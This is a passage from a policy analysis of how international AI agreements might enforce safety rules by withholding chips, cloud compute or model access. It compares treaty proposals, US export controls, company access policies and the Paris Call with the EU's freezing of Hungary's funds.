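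*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the US and its democratic allies use their lead in AI in a similar way. The proposal is modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. They would put pressure on states that did not comply mainly by denying them chips and data centres.

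*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then use export controls to stop countries without a certificate from importing advanced chips. Access would depend on a country's safety regulation, whereas under O'Keefe's plan it would also depend on which countries the US and its allies accept as partners.

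The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter because it is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers such AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggest licensing should begin. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

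Only parties to the treaty could own or operate large clusters of AI chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a technical body would have to approve each transfer. These rules would partly solve the problem of chips already delivered, because inspectors would know where the chips were and other states could disable them more easily if a government broke the treaty.

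An Executive Council, at first only the US and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. It would also approve "challenge inspections" of suspected breaches, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. This would give the treaty's two most important members more protection than Hungary, which could not veto the freeze on its funds. The US and China would still run their own intelligence operations to check on each other.

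| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A country has no certificate or loses it | The International AI Organization certifies, and member states apply the restrictions | Loss of export markets for AI products, and possibly of imported chips and models |
| O'Keefe | A state stays outside the framework or breaks its rules | The US and its allies | Loss of chips and data centres |
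| Secure Chips Agreement | A country's AI regulation has no certificate | An international AI agency certifies, and exporting states enforce | No imports of advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | A state stays outside the treaty or breaks it | The US and China set policy, and member states enforce | Denial of chips to outsiders, then economic sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project |

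These plans assume that a country has something to lose. Many countries have few advanced chips and no leading AI company, so members would have to offer them a benefit before they could threaten to withhold it. Trager and colleagues would have an international body spread safe AI technology, O'Keefe makes sharing one of the members' main commitments, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

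How members share AI also determines how much they can later withhold. After a breach, they can suspend a country's time on a supervised data centre or its account with a model's owner, but if they have given it chips or weights, they can withhold only future deliveries. Canada faced this problem after supplying India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, and Canada could respond only by ending further cooperation. But a poorer country may reasonably prefer its own chips, so that its hospitals and schools don't depend on a service that foreign governments could suspend.

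### American export controls in practice

The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It has also tried schemes that offer access in return for security measures. Under one, which took effect in October 2024, foreign data centres that meet physical security and cybersecurity standards can receive chips under a general authorisation, without a separate application for each shipment. The US Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to create a "trusted ecosystem" for advanced computing, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

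The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off. A large middle group could buy limited numbers of chips, and a government in it could raise its limit by making a security agreement with Washington. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful models, unless their developers had published them.

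This rule came close to making compute conditional on a country's conduct. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS intended it to give advanced chips and models to destinations and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. But those measures mainly protected American technology from theft and diversion. They did not require a country to regulate dangerous AI in general, which the scheme by Trager and colleagues would do.

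Nobody can know how well the rule would have worked. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. BIS formally repealed most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal also removed the export-control category for model weights.

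In the meantime, the US government used individual licences and partnerships. In November 2025, it authorised two state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* eased policy towards China by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip and others of similar or lower power, if the sales met certain conditions.

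The State Department also built Pax Silica, a partnership that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion essay, notes that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. This suggests that access to American technology can attract governments that have poor relations with each other. But Pax Silica offers cooperation on supply chains, so it doesn't show whether they would accept limits on AI development in exchange for access.

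### The US rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, companies in China could use American chips by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through remote access. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose parent company is.

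"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 is rated at 15,824, so the limit equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824). That is enough for serious work. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 760 would take about two weeks to reach 10²⁴, the level at which their treaty would ban training.

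The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. If an operator later starts serving such customers above the limit, it needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain one or risk losing future exports. The US can thus control how companies use chips they already have by threatening to withhold new ones, without disabling any. This works only while the operator expects to need more American chips.

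The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted from these countries. The US is restricting access for whole countries, as the EU did with Hungary, but because of smuggling rather than a breach of an agreement.

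BIS imposed these restrictions without the usual advance notice, and the public can comment only until 19 January 2027, two months after they took effect. A government acting alone can withhold compute much faster than the EU suspended Hungary's funds. But it can also change course quickly, as the US did with the AI Diffusion Rule, and other states have no vote on its decisions. An AI agreement that relied on American export licences would need some way to hold the US to its commitments.

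### Company limits on model access

AI companies already refuse service to some countries and customers. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by owners in China or another unsupported country. It was concerned that such companies could use subsidiaries abroad to reach its models. OpenAI has also required organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its most advanced models.

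These measures show that a company can apply a rule based on ownership as well as location. But they depend on honest information about customers, and each company sets its own terms. A government excluded by one company could turn to a rival unless the agreement bound all the leading developers. Governments would also have to decide whether to block a whole population or only the state and the AI companies that broke the rules. Providers control access to each account, so they could block a ministry without blocking a hospital, which is harder to do with a ban on chips.

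Companies have their own interests in these decisions, such as protecting their technology or avoiding trouble with their home government. None of these company policies includes conditions that a foreign government could meet by changing its safety laws. Under an agreement, national regulators would therefore need the power to order a provider to cut off a user and to restore access once the state complied.

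### Do current declarations contain penalties?

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could judge whether states were keeping their promises, but the leaders were appealing for future rules and did not create it.

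Governments and companies made more specific promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits signatories to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish findings that are not sensitive. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and build ways to shut down the models they control, while governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

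The Paris Call contains no penalty for breaking these commitments. It names no body to decide whether a signatory has broken them, and it does not make access to chips, cloud computing or models conditional on compliance. It says that "clear incentives" can encourage safety but does not specify any. Developers must follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so enforcement depends on each country's own law. The signatories agreed to explore whether an international mechanism would help with sharing information about incidents, but they did not agree to create one.

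*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. That criticism is fair, since the declaration also sets no common limits on risk, without which a breach would be hard to establish. A voluntary text may still have attracted companies that would have rejected one with sanctions.

Stanciuc's published list of signatories has six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's has nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the US, China, Google or Meta.

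The signatories nevertheless control some of the benefits an agreement could withhold. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, decide who may use their models. But none of them promised to use these powers against a signatory that broke its commitments, and the US government, which licenses the export of most advanced AI chips, made no commitment.

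## Would withheld compute or model access work as the frozen funds did?

Withholding compute could put real pressure on a state that has no chip industry. It would work less well against China, which is building substitutes and has turned away many of the American chips it was offered. It is hard to see how anyone could use it against the United States. Withholding model access alone would be weaker, because models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only months. No state has yet lost compute or model access for breaking an AI agreement, so these judgements are inferences from Hungary's case and from American export controls, which aim to keep chips from China rather than to make it follow safety rules.

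| Feature | Frozen EU funds | Compute and model access | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the benefit | High, at an estimated 2.8% of GDP a year | High for states without chip makers, lower for China | Documented for China, inferred for others |
| Substitutes | Loans, which Hungary must repay | Open-weight models, Chinese chips, smuggled chips, data centres abroad | Documented |
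| Instalments | Yearly commitments, later payments | Possible for chips; cloud and model access run continuously | Inferred |
| Decision by majority | Yes, in the Council | No, each supplier decides alone | Documented |
| Independent assessor and court | Commission, auditors and Court of Justice | None | Documented |
| Way back | Listed reforms | Would need a new agreement | Inferred |

### Does the target want the benefit?

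Orbán's government wanted the frozen money even while it refused the reforms, but China's government has been less eager for chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS, the US export-control agency, approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A licence, like an EU commitment, only permits a later transfer.

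In August Beijing began to let in small numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding import approval, although Chinese technology firms wanted them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Nvidia then stopped its licensed shipments of these chips without giving a reason.

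Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. Chinese companies bear much of the burden of that choice, as Hungarian towns and universities did of Orbán's. But a threat to withhold chips has little force against a government already limiting purchases of them.

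Most states cannot make that choice because they have no advanced chip factories and could not build them within a decade. A country whose banks, hospitals and ministries run on foreign models has much more to lose than one that hardly uses them, so a threat to withhold access would probably become stronger as AI spreads.

### How good are the substitutes?

Hungary could replace EU grants with loans that it had to repay, whereas a state cut off from a company's models can download an open-weight model for free. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured on an index that combines many benchmarks.

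The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at about three months for October 2025, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities a year later. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen.

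Even ten months behind closed models, the open models are both useful and dangerous. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that businesses pay closed-model companies for. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

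An agreement could not easily keep a sanctioned state from using open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use them, so its government would have to stop publication worldwide to keep the next version from one state. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so this would also require China's cooperation. But the sanctioned state would still need chips to run an open model for millions of people, so withholding both compute and model access would hurt it more than withholding either alone.

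Chips are harder to replace. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and Epoch AI expects its chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei chip takes about eight months to make, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's.

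### How many chips get through anyway?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, from cases in which chips left the legal supply chain and from the number of sellers in China and their volumes, then combined the estimates. Publicly alleged cases alone total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have yet to rule on most of them. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of it.

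CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would give.

American enforcement has not stopped the smuggling of restricted chips to China. According to Fortune (2026), BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. In one case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

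Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia chips that the US bars from export to China, and quotes a trade lawyer who says the training may have taken place in foreign data centres. The American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals. It also requires data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, as Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to linked data centres taken together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several sites.

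A small state would need far fewer chips than China, so smugglers could meet a larger share of its needs, or a friendly government could supply it openly. Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s, so supplying an ally with 50,000 H100-equivalents would take less than 6% of it. China's €1 billion loan to Hungary in 2024 similarly helped a government short of EU money.

### An illustrative case: 120,000 chips in 12 deliveries

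Suppose an agreement promises a state 120,000 chips in 12 equal quarterly deliveries, and inspectors find a breach just after the fifth, when the state has 50,000 chips. These figures are invented, but the length of the procedure comes from Hungary's case, in which about 7.6 months passed between the Commission's notification and the Council's decision.

At that pace, two more deliveries arrive before the members decide, one after three months and one after six. The state then has 70,000 chips, and the members can withhold only the remaining 50,000, or 42% of the total. The result is different if the state rents the same chips in data centres abroad.

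| | Members suspend at once | Members decide after 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the state | It keeps 50,000 and loses 70,000 future chips | It keeps 70,000 and loses 50,000 future chips |
| Chips rented through the cloud | It loses the use of 50,000 and of all later ones | It uses up to 70,000 in the meantime, then loses them all |

A cloud operator can disconnect a customer within hours once someone has decided that it should. This shortens the last step of the procedure but not the investigation. The law may add more time, as the 90-day grace period in the American rule does.

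Members could save time by suspending deliveries provisionally while they investigate. They could also require a fresh certificate of compliance before each delivery. Delay would then hurt the state under scrutiny instead of helping it. But a supplier could also cut off a compliant state by holding up its certificate.

Even an immediate suspension might come too late to prevent the breach. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 50,000 H100s would reach their draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than six hours. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, but even at a third of that speed the run would take less than a day. Withholding later deliveries can deter such a run or limit what the state does afterwards, but to stop the run, inspectors would need to be in the data centre before it starts.

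### How much can AI change in 7.6 months?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model is predicted to complete 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

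A procedure as long as Hungary's would cover about 2.1 doublings (7.6 ÷ 3.6), so the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 4.3 before the members decided. They would be judging a breach that involved far weaker models than those in use by the time of the vote. The procedure would also last almost twice as long as the four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. By the time the members cut off a state's access to closed models, the state could probably download an open-weight model as good as the best closed model at the start of the case.

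Time horizons may overstate how fast AI changes in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure them are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and that AI agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, projections based on METR's figures are 33 times longer than the time horizon OpenAI found in its own research work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

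The fourfold growth is therefore better read as a result for software tests than as a forecast for the economy. Still, the Commission's road and sewage contracts looked much the same at the end of 2022 as they had in April, and the parties to an AI agreement could not count on AI changing so little over the same length of time.

### Who would hold the power to withhold?

The EU governments controlled a common budget, so a qualified majority could stop money that would otherwise have gone to Hungary. The members of an AI agreement would have no common stock of chips. The supply of chips and model access depends on American export licences, a few chip designers, TSMC, Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory and a few mostly American firms that own the best closed models. A vote among the members would not cut off access unless the governments of the supplier countries had promised in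 advance to carry it out.

Chip companies may have a financial reason to keep supplying, because they lose sales when they stop. Under EU rules, by contrast, other governments save money when a member loses its funds. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce the company's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, though Nvidia expects demand elsewhere to make up for it.

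American decisions on the H200 also show how much export licences can depend on politics. After a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he would allow the sales, and the formal change in January 2026 followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. The government also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the US. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The November rule then came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi again.

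None of this is unusual in trade policy, and the US never promised to judge China by its AI safety laws. But a state has little reason to change its laws in exchange for chips if a summit or a lobbyist may decide whether it gets them. The EU's release of €10.2 billion in December 2023 raised a similar doubt, but in that case the European Parliament could at least sue.

A state denied American chips has no comparable remedy. It could complain to the World Trade Organization, but the US maintains that no trade panel may review its national-security measures. The export controls also lack a neutral assessor. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, directed the November rule, and neither is an impartial judge of whether another country regulates AI safely.

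An agreement could give the assessment to an international agency and the final decision to a court or arbitration panel. The remaining difficulty would be getting the supplier governments to accept rulings that cost them money or annoy an ally.

### What if the rule-breaker is a supplier?

Withholding money puts the most pressure on countries that receive a lot of it. The EU would have had far less to withhold from Germany or the Netherlands, which pay in much more than they get back. Withholding compute has the same limit in a more extreme form, because the US and China are the members most likely to build dangerous AI and also the hardest to cut off.

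If the US broke an agreement, it would still have its chips, its data centres and its companies' models. Taiwan could do some damage by withholding new chips, South Korea by withholding memory, and the Netherlands by refusing to supply or service chipmaking machines. But these governments rely on American technology and, above all, on American military protection, so they would be most reluctant to act against the US, even though enforcement would depend on them in that case.

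Withholding might still work between suppliers if each controlled something the other could not quickly replace. China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of these metals. It announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce. This was a trade dispute, and no neutral body decided who was in the wrong. But it shows that two large powers can restrain each other by withholding goods, without any voting procedure, though a small country that depends on both has no such protection.

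### Retaliation and the search for independence

Hungary retaliated with its vetoes, but it stayed in the EU and the Commission could still inspect its contracts. A state that loses access to chips might instead expel the inspectors, and the other members would know less about its AI than before.

North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors after its suppliers suspended oil deliveries. Under a 1994 agreement, it had stopped running its plutonium reactor in return for yearly deliveries of heavy fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The US accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and the international consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries that November. North Korea had ordered the inspectors out by the end of December, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The cheating began before the suspension, so the suspension did not cause the programme, but it removed one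 of North Korea's reasons to keep the inspectors.

Withholding also encourages the target, and others who see it happen, to look for another supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI chips will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 in 2025. The US export controls cannot explain all of that growth, because China wanted its own chip industry long before they began in 2022. But they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy inferior domestic chips, and Beijing a reason to distrust the H200 even when Washington offered it.

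Hungary could never have built a substitute for the EU budget, so a second freeze would have been about as effective as the first. Each cut-off of chips, by contrast, probably makes the next one less effective. That is a reason to use the threat rarely, and only for breaches that an outside body has confirmed. Because of the memory bottleneck, the threat would probably remain fairly effective until around 2030, and longer for states without a chip industry.

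### Harm to users in the sanctioned state

Hardly any evidence exists on what happens to a population that loses AI services, so Hungary's experience is the best guide. Its government could pay signed grants from its own budget but could not replace the research partnerships that the trust universities lost.

Losing an AI service is more like losing a partnership than losing a grant, because money can't immediately replace it. If a hospital reads scans with a foreign model and loses access, it can't restore the service the same day by spending more. Hungary's freeze took months and mostly stopped future payments, so people had time to adjust, while a cloud operator can end a service overnight. That speed makes withholding cloud access attractive as a sanction but also more dangerous to users.

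Members could reduce the harm by giving hospitals, schools and utilities a long notice period while cutting off state laboratories and large training runs immediately. They could also exempt small users, since a clinic needs far less compute than a developer training an advanced model. A government could abuse the exemptions by running its own work through a hospital's account, so operators would have to watch for unusual use.

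Open-weight models weaken the sanction, but they also protect users. A school that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one that is some months older. If members tried to prevent this, the stronger sanction would mainly hurt ordinary people, because a determined government would be the last user to run out of alternatives.

### Should members ever withhold safety help?

Safety help includes tests for dangerous capabilities, warnings about incidents, security fixes and methods for keeping models under control. The case for always sharing it is that an AI accident or a stolen model can harm people far beyond one country's borders, and a state that has broken the rules is probably more likely than others to have an accident or have a model stolen. Withholding the help would then increase the danger the agreement is meant to reduce.

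The EU followed similar logic when it blocked Hungary's cohesion money but exempted spending that helped the country meet the conditions. The United States did something comparable after 2001, when it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons even though it had imposed sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998.

The case against free safety help is that some of it also makes AI more capable. A better method for making a model follow instructions makes the model more useful for a forbidden project, and a detailed test for cyberattack skills can show a developer how to train a model in those skills. Free help might also encourage a government to take risks if it expected others to deal with the consequences.

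These objections are good reasons to hold back particular tools, but much weaker reasons to withhold incident warnings and security fixes, which give a rule-breaker little it could use to build a stronger model. Withholding fixes could also do harm, since Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that cheap AI can now exploit flaws that users have not yet patched. Criminals could take over unprotected computers in the sanctioned state and use them to attack other countries.

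Exempting security fixes would also make it harder to withhold chip software updates as a sanction, because some updates close security holes. A supplier could keep sending those and withhold only the ones that improve performance, provided it issues the two separately.
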